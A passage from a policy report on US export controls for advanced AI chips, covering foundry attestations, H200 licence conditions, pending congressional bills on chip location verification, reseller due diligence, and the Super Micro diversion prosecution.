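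- **The designer vouches for the chip.** A datasheet or signed statement that gives its TPP and performance density, and shows it to be below the line, is enough if it comes from an "approved" or "authorised" designer. BIS approved 33 companies at the outset, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla. An authorised designer is one that BIS has not yet vetted, but that has its headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country, has no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to let the foundry report on it.
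- **The foundry packages the chip itself,** outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packaging firm does the packaging** and makes the same statement. The first list had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

If the package contains no high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no separate figure for 2028.

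The foundry can estimate the transistor count without opening the design file by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. On a process that fits 100 million, a 250 mm² die could hold at most 25 billion, so a package with one die passes. A package with two of these dies counts as 50 billion and fails, which is why it matters so much who does the packaging. The estimate may be well above the true count, since designers rarely fill every square millimetre. In a close case, the foundry can get a more accurate count by running standard design-checking software on the customer's file.

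Under this rule, a company like Sophgo could not have vouched for its own chip, because a designer headquartered in China cannot be approved or authorised. The foundry or an approved packager would have had to count the transistors in the finished product and attest to the count.

Foundries must also report on authorised designers every quarter. Each report names the designer and a contact person, lists the relevant chips by product name and quantity, and includes a vetting form on the designer. The form has questions about the company's legitimacy, matches between any party to the deal and a US restricted-party list, and general warning signs, such as a buyer who seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few of them can make such chips, while they work with far more designers and packagers.

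Authorised status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, only designers that had applied for approval would have kept it, and only for 180 days. Shortly before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, told S&P Global that the change preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. The extension also left BIS relying on assurances from companies it had not vetted for most of 2026. Applicants for approval must disclose who owns them and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

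The rule deals well with the kind of deception TSMC appears to have suffered, in which a customer misdescribes a chip before production. It does little to stop buyers from later diverting chips that were described honestly. It also relies heavily on approved designers, whose statements a foundry can accept without doing its own count. That is probably reasonable for a company like Nvidia, which publishes its specifications and has thousands of customers who would notice if they were wrong.

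### Selling the H200 to China

Even after classifying a chip accurately, a designer may have to meet further conditions before selling it. The January 2026 policy that opened case-by-case review for the H200 attaches several duties to each sale to China. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives AMD's MI325X as another example of a qualifying chip. AMD's published figures give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, so the limit is just above the performance of a product that was already on sale.

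An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States. The laboratory can choose a sample rather than test every chip, and it must confirm that processing performance, memory speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth are no higher than stated in the application. It must have its headquarters in the US and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments from any other country. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore has to be sent to the United States before it can go to China.

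Under the volume limit, China and Macau together may receive no more than half of the processing performance that the seller has shipped to US customers in the same product, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. This weakens the incentive to design special chips for China, because a product with no US customers has an allowance of zero. BIS also says the policy applies to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

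The seller must also certify that exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that they will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The second claim is hard to assess because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so capacity used for one could often have gone to the other. A strict BIS reviewer could refuse almost any application on that ground whenever American buyers are waiting.

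The most far-reaching duties concern the customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the physical security at the buyer's site, and obtain the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and pass them to BIS. If the buyer rents out compute, the seller must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Nvidia would therefore be answerable for what a Chinese cloud provider does with its customers' models, though Nvidia has no obvious way to observe this. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026) that the rule effectively requires the recipient to adopt a compliance framework and demonstrate it to the US government's satisfaction.

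BIS has approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send to China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports these figures from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. The approved chips had not necessarily been sold, and it was unclear how many had reached China. The total covers AI chips from both companies, not only H200s.

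The committee noted that four approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr adds that some recipients joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The listings suggest that one part of the government was approving customers that another part had serious doubts about. They do not prove that a seller certified something false, because the list and the export rules' definition of a military end user are separate tests.

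### The AI Overwatch Act

The negotiated defence bill, which neither chamber had passed as of 8 December 2026, would turn parts of this policy into statute. Its AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to "countries of concern", including China, for at least 18 months, according to a statement from its Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). An earlier version had set the ban at two years, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a July news item on the senator's website.

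The ban would mostly write into law the policy Nvidia faces now. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the 21,000 limit, so BIS already presumes that it will deny a licence to export one to China. But that presumption is agency policy, which the administration can change without Congress. Under the bill, it would have to persuade Congress to change the law or wait for the ban to expire.

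The Act's larger practical effect may be on sales of weaker chips such as the H200. Before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports will not undermine American supply, divert foundry capacity, break the rules on end users, or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. Sellers already make much the same promises to BIS, but the Act would require the Department to vouch for them. It would also forbid blanket approvals.

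It is less clear how much power this gives Congress. The July item describes inserting Congress into export decisions, but Banks's list of key provisions includes certification and no vote to block a licence. Certification alone would give members information and someone to hold responsible, but not a veto.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act concerns the machines foundries use. If Chinese foundries could buy the best chipmaking tools, Chinese designers would have less need for TSMC or Nvidia, and the duties on those two companies would be less effective. The Act puts pressure on allied countries because some of the most important tools are made there, notably by ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

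Chris McGuire, the former White House official who described the Blackwell ban, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the Act, but that toolmakers would still lose the right to use American technology in several important machines they can now export to China. A Dutch or Japanese company that relies on American parts or software would then have to give up the Chinese sale or redesign the machine without that technology.

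### The arguments over both measures

Banks calls the competition with China an arms race and says the winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". The measures have bipartisan support. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, worked with Banks to get them into the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had earlier advanced versions of both measures, along with the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking measure.

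Lawmakers began to examine China's access to US chips more closely after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. Criticism of Huang, and doubts about whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export law, pushed lawmakers to back the export-control package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The controversy helps explain the timing of the package, but not whether an 18-month ban is a good idea.

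Much of the technology industry opposed the measures. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House by late September to remove or soften them, while Warren warned that corporate profits might override national security. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the columnist Todd Tiahrt (2026) argues that Congress can protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry by leaving such provisions out of the defence bill. Chow reported in July that Beijing had called the proposals a threat to global supply chains.

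The industry's strongest argument, which Huang has made for years, is that if American companies cannot sell to China, Chinese customers will pay Huawei to improve its chips instead. The incentive is real, but Huawei can act on it only as fast as it can manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which suggests that it cannot replace the missing chips soon. The two Acts therefore depend closely on each other. A ban on Blackwell sales raises demand for Chinese chips, and it will hold back Chinese AI only while Chinese foundries struggle to meet that demand. If allied toolmakers keep supplying those foundries, the industry's argument will become stronger each year.

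## Should chip designers have to check where their chips end up?

Performance thresholds, foundry checks and licence conditions mostly apply before a chip leaves its seller. Smuggling usually happens later, when the designer may hear nothing about a chip until someone requests a repair or software update. The Chip Security Act would make location verification a condition of exporting AI chips. It is one of the three chip measures in the negotiated defence bill, which neither chamber had passed as of 8 December 2026, so exporters do not yet have a general duty to verify where their chips are.

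### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before its export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Representative Bill Huizenga's companion bill in the House of Representatives, also called the *Chip Security Act*, used almost the same words.

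Lawmakers soon began to loosen it. In July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, extended the deadline to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which could cover an inspection as well as something inside the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later replacement on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the replacement's main clause, which kept the one-year deadline and required a check, "to the maximum extent practicable", on whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

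In late June Huizenga offered a fuller text for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It drops "maximum extent practicable" and requires verification only as far as is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department itself would send to Congress. An administration that disliked chip tracking could therefore recommend light verification and have to do little more.

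| | May 2025 bills | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Accepted methods | Any mechanism that implements location verification | Inspections, attestations, pings or another method Commerce accepts |
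| Reports to BIS | Mandatory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Interfering with diverted chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they work | No instruction to require kill switches |
| Waiver | None | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The second row matters because the June amendment requires a mechanism only for diversion to destinations of concern, which are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce names. It might therefore not cover the first leg of a journey that ends in China, such as a reseller moving servers from Malaysia to Thailand against the terms of a licence. The 2025 bills would have required a licence holder who learned of that move to tell BIS.

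The Business Times reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act. Negotiators had five months to change the June terms, so those terms are only a guide to what Congress will vote on.

### The June amendment, duty by duty

The amendment covers AI chips under entry 3A090, computers that contain them and a few related categories, but only if companies design or market them for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States. The last exclusion creates a gap, because a smuggler could buy servers in Texas without the security mechanism and ship them abroad. Designers might close the gap by putting the same software on every chip they sell, but the amendment would not require this.

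It also does not specifically require the chip designer to act. Commerce would have to require that exported products be secure, and would also have to seek comments on which companies the duty should bind. A foundry is exempt unless it also designs the chip. In practice, which company has to act depends on the method. Nvidia is the obvious company to write software that runs deep inside an Nvidia chip, while a server maker or cloud provider could arrange inspections without Nvidia's help. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

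Separately, Commerce could keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. The 2025 bills let it demand the necessary information from licence holders. The June amendment extends this power to cover anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, so a foundry exempt from the main duty might still have to provide information.

The amendment recognises four kinds of mechanism:

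- **Inspections:** periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- **Attestations:** periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable. A US company would have to certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
- **Pings:** a timed exchange of signals between the chip and a trusted server.
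- **Anything else** that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip illegally.

Attestation would suit a company like Microsoft, which runs its own data centres abroad and could sign a statement without touching the chips. The more intrusive methods would then be left for smaller cloud companies and customers who buy through resellers, where most of the risk probably lies. The June text still calls for "periodic" inspections. Rehman noticed that these need not be unannounced, so a dishonest operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Commerce could fix this in its rule by requiring visits at short notice, which nuclear inspectors sometimes make.

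Under the 2025 bills, a licence holder had to report promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The June amendment leaves it to Commerce whether to require reporting, but makes the duty easier to trigger. A company could have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stops responding would therefore eventually have to be reported, whereas under the 2025 wording a seller could argue that a lack of response was not credible information.

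If the president signed a law with the June deadlines at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose a rule by late September and issue the final rule by the end of the year. The 95 days between the proposal and the final rule would be a short time for a technical regulation that affects thousands of companies abroad. Commerce would then assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could take two more years to require them. Rehman finds such timeframes far too long given how fast AI is advancing, but notes that they are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

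Commerce could also waive any of the requirements. It would first have to find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers have not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. Huawei's current output would make the last finding hard to support, though this could change if its production grows. Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

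The government's costs look small. The Congressional Budget Office, CBO (2026), estimated in May that the House bill would create work for ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. The estimate excludes companies' spending, and Congress would still have to provide the $12 million.

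### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so the chip can be no further away than

distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. Radio signals through air or space travel about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier would assume 300 km per millisecond and draw the circle with a radius of 1,500 km.

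A landmark in Singapore could check servers licensed for Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km away.

| Round-trip time | Limit by fibre | Limit at the speed of light | What the landmark in Singapore can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | The chip is in Singapore, southern Malaysia or a nearby part of Indonesia |
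| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip is not in Hainan or mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | The chip could be in Johor or in southern China |
| 100 ms | 10,000 km | 15,000 km | The chip could be almost anywhere in Asia |

The check must also confirm that the right chip replied. Otherwise, the owner could leave a cheap computer in Johor to reply in place of servers that had gone to Shenzhen. So the landmark sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the designer placed inside it. The landmark then compares the signature with the designer's records. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old reply.

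One landmark can only place a chip within a circle, while several can place it in the area where their circles overlap. For export control, it is enough to show that the circle around Singapore does not touch China, so a verifier does not need the chip's precise position.

This works well for Johor but much less well near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there could rule China out only if the chip replied within about one millisecond. Even if the chip were in the same city, ordinary delays in network equipment and in the chip itself could use up that time. The verifier could subtract an allowance for these delays, but then a smuggler who found a way to reply faster than expected could make a chip seem closer than it was. Inspections are probably better in such places.

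### Slow replies and missing replies

A fast reply is strong evidence that a server is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because signals can be delayed for many innocent reasons. Traffic from Johor might be routed through Tokyo, for example, or held up by a busy router. An 80-millisecond reply from a licensed server therefore does not show that anyone has moved it. The sensible response is to try again, perhaps from another landmark, and keep the fastest time. A server that used to reply in 3 milliseconds but never again replies in under 40 deserves an inquiry.

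When a chip doesn't contact any landmark, the reason is harder to determine. The chip might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or behind a firewall, and some careful operators keep their machines off the internet. An owner who wants to avoid detection can stop the chip from contacting landmarks, so a scheme that ignores silent chips would catch only careless smugglers.

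Following up every missed check could overwhelm BIS. Suppose a million covered chips are abroad in 125,000 servers, and one server in 200 misses its monthly check because of a fault or maintenance. That makes 625 alerts a month for an agency that would gain about ten employees. Giving the exporter a few weeks to ask the customer what had happened would resolve most of them, which is presumably why the June amendment allows time for repairs. Inspectors would then have far fewer servers to visit.

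There are also two ways to evade the check without silencing the chip. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place, and someone who corrupted a landmark or the designer's records could make a false reply look genuine. The key is probably the bigger concern, because the smuggler has the chip in hand and plenty of time to work on it. The check's reliability therefore depends heavily on how well the designer has protected the key, and the timing calculation cannot be used to measure that protection.

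Even a genuine, fast reply to a ping does not show who is using the chip. If a Beijing company rents a server in Johor over the internet, the server will still pass every location check.

### Which methods hold up

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most systematic comparison of the options. It sorts them into five families and judges each by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner in October 2026.

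- **Physical inspections:** inspectors visit the site and look at the chips.
- **Mail-in inspections:** the owner sends hardware away for examination.
- **Video inspections:** the owner shows the chips to a remote inspector.
- **Inventory management tools:** software keeps track of the owner's machines.
- **Geolocation:** the chip's position comes from satellite signals such as GPS, from the networks it connects to, or from pings.

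Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. CSET found that every other method falls short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The owner controls what a video camera records and which machine the inventory software runs on. GPS signals are faint inside a building and fairly easy to imitate, and an owner can disguise a chip's network address by routing its traffic through another country.

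CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria. The June amendment is more permissive. Its attestation option relies on a company's word and on the company's continued control of the chips, and a bare statement from the owner probably would not count as verifiable under CSET's test. The open-ended fourth option could allow even weaker methods if Commerce applied it generously.

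CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. In every scenario, pings were expected to find at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections, probably because an inspector has to travel to every site, while a landmark can check another thousand chips for almost nothing.

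It is impressive that the result holds in every scenario, but the scenarios all come from one model, so any mistake in that model could affect them all. Any such model must assume how often diverted chips will come online where a landmark can reach them, how many of the chips that don't respond have been smuggled, and how long a secret key will stay secret. Smugglers would also adapt once they knew about the scheme, and nobody yet has data on how. Feldgoise himself says that pings have serious limitations. He expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but calls the size of any deterrent effect unknowable. CSET also sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

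Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had already favoured pings in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). They judged that Nvidia's H100 could probably support the method through an update to its firmware (the low-level software that runs a device), without a new chip. They expected the cost to be modest, since the main addition would be a network of landmark servers. Their study and CSET's favour the same method, but both are desk research and can't replace a trial in which skilled attackers try to defeat the check.

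### Backdoors and kill switches

The most heated dispute is over whether location verification would make the chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location features could compromise the systems that run on the chips, in allied countries as well as in the United States. The general point is sound, because every function that answers outside messages adds code in which someone might find a flaw, and banks, hospitals and military systems increasingly rely on these chips.

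How serious the danger is depends on what the function can do. Three ideas get mixed up in this debate:

| Feature | What it does | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ping | Signs a number so that a landmark can time the reply | The chip's approximate location, or a way in if the code has a flaw |
| Geofence | Stops or slows the chip outside an approved area | The ability to disrupt a chip by making it misjudge its location |
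| Kill switch | Disables the chip on a remote command | The ability to shut down many chips at once |

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. A ping that the designer documents openly and that can only sign a number is not a backdoor in this sense. A kill switch would be much more dangerous, since one stolen key could let an attacker disable data centres around the world.

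The worry about kill switches has a basis in the 2025 bills, which would have required Commerce to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and to mandate any mechanism it found appropriate. A kill switch is clearly one such method. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote a few days later that Nvidia chips should have neither backdoors nor kill switches. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s with built-in official access, in which researchers found flaws.

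The June amendment addresses much of this. It drops the study of ways to alter diverted chips and specifies that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. It also does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

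These clauses are weaker than a ban. They stop Commerce from claiming that the Act obliges it to require kill switches, but they do not prohibit it from requiring them, and the amendment expressly preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. If Congress wants to reassure foreign customers, a flat prohibition would be clearer. It would not weaken the location scheme, because checking a chip's location by ping does not require the power to turn the chip off.

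The clause on hardware changes involves more of a trade-off. A scheme that needs no new hardware avoids a redesign that could take years, and it can cover chips already in production. But designers can protect a secret key better if they plan for it when they design the chip, and a software-only check is limited by the protection existing chips already have.

Even a harmless ping to check a chip's location produces sensitive data. A register of every exported AI chip, with its location and user, would interest Chinese intelligence as much as it would interest BIS. The June amendment directs Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms, and to explain how the rules would work in countries that restrict data transfers. Exporters could limit the exposure by keeping the records themselves and reporting only failed checks to BIS.

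### Would foreign customers still buy?

Some industry groups worry that American companies would lose sales if chips were tracked. A buyer in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates may resent having to prove its chips' location to a foreign government every month, and a ministry might prefer a supplier that doesn't require this. Nvidia has good reason to care, since its competitors in China can advertise chips without American tracking.

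Supporters argue that location checks would help sales abroad. According to the 2025 bills, security mechanisms would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that a group of companies backed the bill in a letter and strongly disputed the claim that it would hamper sales abroad. Supporters say the bill would let American companies sell to places such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China.

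The licence requirements that BIS imposed on Malaysia and Indonesia in November 2026 illustrate this argument, since buyers there now face paperwork and delay that a reliable location check might spare them. The June amendment would require Commerce to send Congress any recommendations it has for looser controls on chips with these mechanisms, but it would not require Commerce to loosen any controls. Customers would therefore bear the burden first and might never benefit. A guaranteed exemption for buyers who pass the checks would make the supporters' case much stronger.

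For now, few buyers could switch from American chips even if they wanted to, which limits how many sales Nvidia could lose to Huawei. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. This gap also makes each smuggled chip more valuable in China, so smugglers can afford to spend more on defeating the checks.

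### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

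Foster wants the bill to pass, and an unrecorded remark is weak evidence on its own. But the remark is consistent with what Nvidia has already built. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

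Fleet Intelligence serves customers who want to know where their machines are and have no reason to deceive it, while an export control has to work on an owner who is trying to cheat. Still, Foster's account and Nvidia's tool both suggest that a chip can report its location, so "infeasible" is hard to defend. "Untested" is more accurate, at least for a scheme that covers hundreds of thousands of chips and has to withstand well-funded smugglers.

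The inspections and attestations in the June amendment need no new technology, so the industry's objection applies mainly to pings. Commerce could start with those options and run a pilot in which independent engineers try to defeat a ping on chips in their own possession. The amendment requires Commerce to estimate the cost of circumventing the mechanisms on a large scale, but the estimate could come as late as two years after enactment, a year after the first rule is due.

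## What must server makers, distributors and resellers check?

Congress has not yet required location checks on chips, so the main safeguard between the chip designer and the data centre is what each seller learns about its buyer. Server makers, distributors and resellers often lose track of a chip soon after delivery, so nearly all of their duties apply before they ship it.

### One order, from enquiry to delivery

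Suppose a reseller in Singapore receives an order for 100 H200 servers from a company in Malaysia. The sale is a re-export, so US rules apply even though neither company is American.

The reseller would normally start by checking the names and addresses in the deal against the Consolidated Screening List, a US government database that combines the Entity List with other lists of restricted parties. The search takes a few minutes, and no general rule requires it. But a seller that supplies a listed company without the necessary licence breaks the law, and BIS can impose a civil penalty even if the seller did so unknowingly. For a large sale, the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction. An order like this one might be worth $40 million, so the penalty could reach about $80 million.

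The seller also has to find out where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, because a Chinese parent triggers a licence requirement wherever the servers are going. Sending servers to Malaysia now requires a licence too, unless an exclusion applies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the end-user statement a seller should ask for. In it, the customer states whether it will use the servers, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out the compute, and names the end user if that is someone else. The customer also gives the address where the servers will run and the location of its parent's headquarters, and promises to follow the US rules and pass them on to its own customers. A named person signs the statement.

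A dishonest buyer may sign false statements, so the reseller needs to check the buyer's answers against facts the buyer does not control, such as how much electricity the data centre can supply. An H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 100 of them need about a megawatt, plus cooling. BIS recommends getting a written attestation from the data centre that it can run the servers and that the end user is allowed to operate there. It describes site visits as best practice, with independent auditors as an alternative. It also advises closer scrutiny of data centres that can power 10 megawatts or more of these servers, roughly 1,000 machines.

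If a doubt remains after all this, the reseller should refuse the order or refer it to BIS.

### Eleven red flags for AI chips

BIS issued that guidance on 13 May 2025 in response to diversion schemes it had identified. It contains 11 red flags specific to AI chips, which supplement the general list, and seven recommended checks.

Several of the red flags concern the customer's identity. A customer might give a home address for an order far too large for one person, have almost no online presence, or share an address with a restricted party. Its stated premises might be a law office or a virtual office. Other red flags concern information the customer cannot or will not provide, such as the final delivery address, where its parent company is headquartered, or whether the data centre has enough power, cooling and space. A cloud provider's refusal to affirm that none of its users are headquartered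 in China is also a red flag.

Two of the flags are so broad that they do little to help a seller tell honest customers from dishonest ones. One applies to a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, and the other to a customer that did but has received significantly more since. Demand for these chips has soared since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly every serious buyer fits one description or the other. Staff may get used to explaining these flags away and start doing the same with more informative ones.

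The flag about power and space is probably the most useful, because a 20-megawatt grid connection is much harder to fake than a website. But the flag is about whether a data centre can "affirm" that it has the infrastructure. A seller that accepts the affirmation without asking for a power contract or visiting the site has only the data centre's own statement as evidence.

### What is law and what is advice

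Most of the recommended checks are voluntary. The regulations behind them are not, and the two interact.

| What a seller does | Status |
|---|---|
| Gets a licence when the chip, destination, buyer's headquarters or end use requires one | Binding |
| Stops when it knows of a violation, or is aware that one is highly probable | Binding |
| Keeps records of the transaction for five years | Binding |
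| Avoids false statements in export papers and to BIS | Binding |
| Looks into a red flag | Guidance, but ignoring one can be evidence of knowledge |
| Obtains an end-user statement | Advice, unless a licence or a specific rule demands one |
| Gets a data centre's attestation or visits the site | Advice, with the same exception |

A seller breaks no rule by skipping a site visit, but if the servers then disappear, prosecutors can point to the published red flags and ask how the seller missed the risk. The law firm Hughes Hubbard interpreted BIS's May 2025 publications as preparation for more enforcement based on "high probability", the looser of the two standards in the legal definition of knowledge.

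In the same guidance, BIS also put pressure on foreign resellers by warning that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List even if they had broken no export rule. The grounds would be conduct against US security interests, such as training models that could support Chinese military intelligence. A listing can cut a reseller off from its American suppliers, so a firm in Singapore has a commercial reason to follow the guidance even though no court would enforce it.

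### Chinese companies outside China

The rule on buyers with a Chinese parent caused confusion for a year. BIS introduced it on 17 November 2023. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into another section of the regulations, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, some sellers were unsure whether the older rule still applied.

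On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied. The document is guidance, but the rule it restates is binding. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had been in place since 2023.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said BIS had to issue the statement because it had failed to enforce its own controls. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through the gap. That number is hard to check, but BIS did anticipate that some chips had reached the wrong owners. It told bona fide data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, and Hogan Lovells understood this to include chips that had arrived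 without a valid licence.

That reprieve covers operators but not the companies that sold them the chips. BIS instead referred readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure. A distributor that sold servers to a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia during the year of confusion would therefore have to decide whether to report itself.

### The Super Micro prosecution

The largest known test of these checks is a criminal case in New York. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against three people linked to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker who worked as a contractor. Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges, and no court has ruled on the allegations against him or Chang.

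The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how servers allegedly reached China. Liaw and Chang directed executives at a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers, which were often assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to Company-1. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had a licence to export them there.

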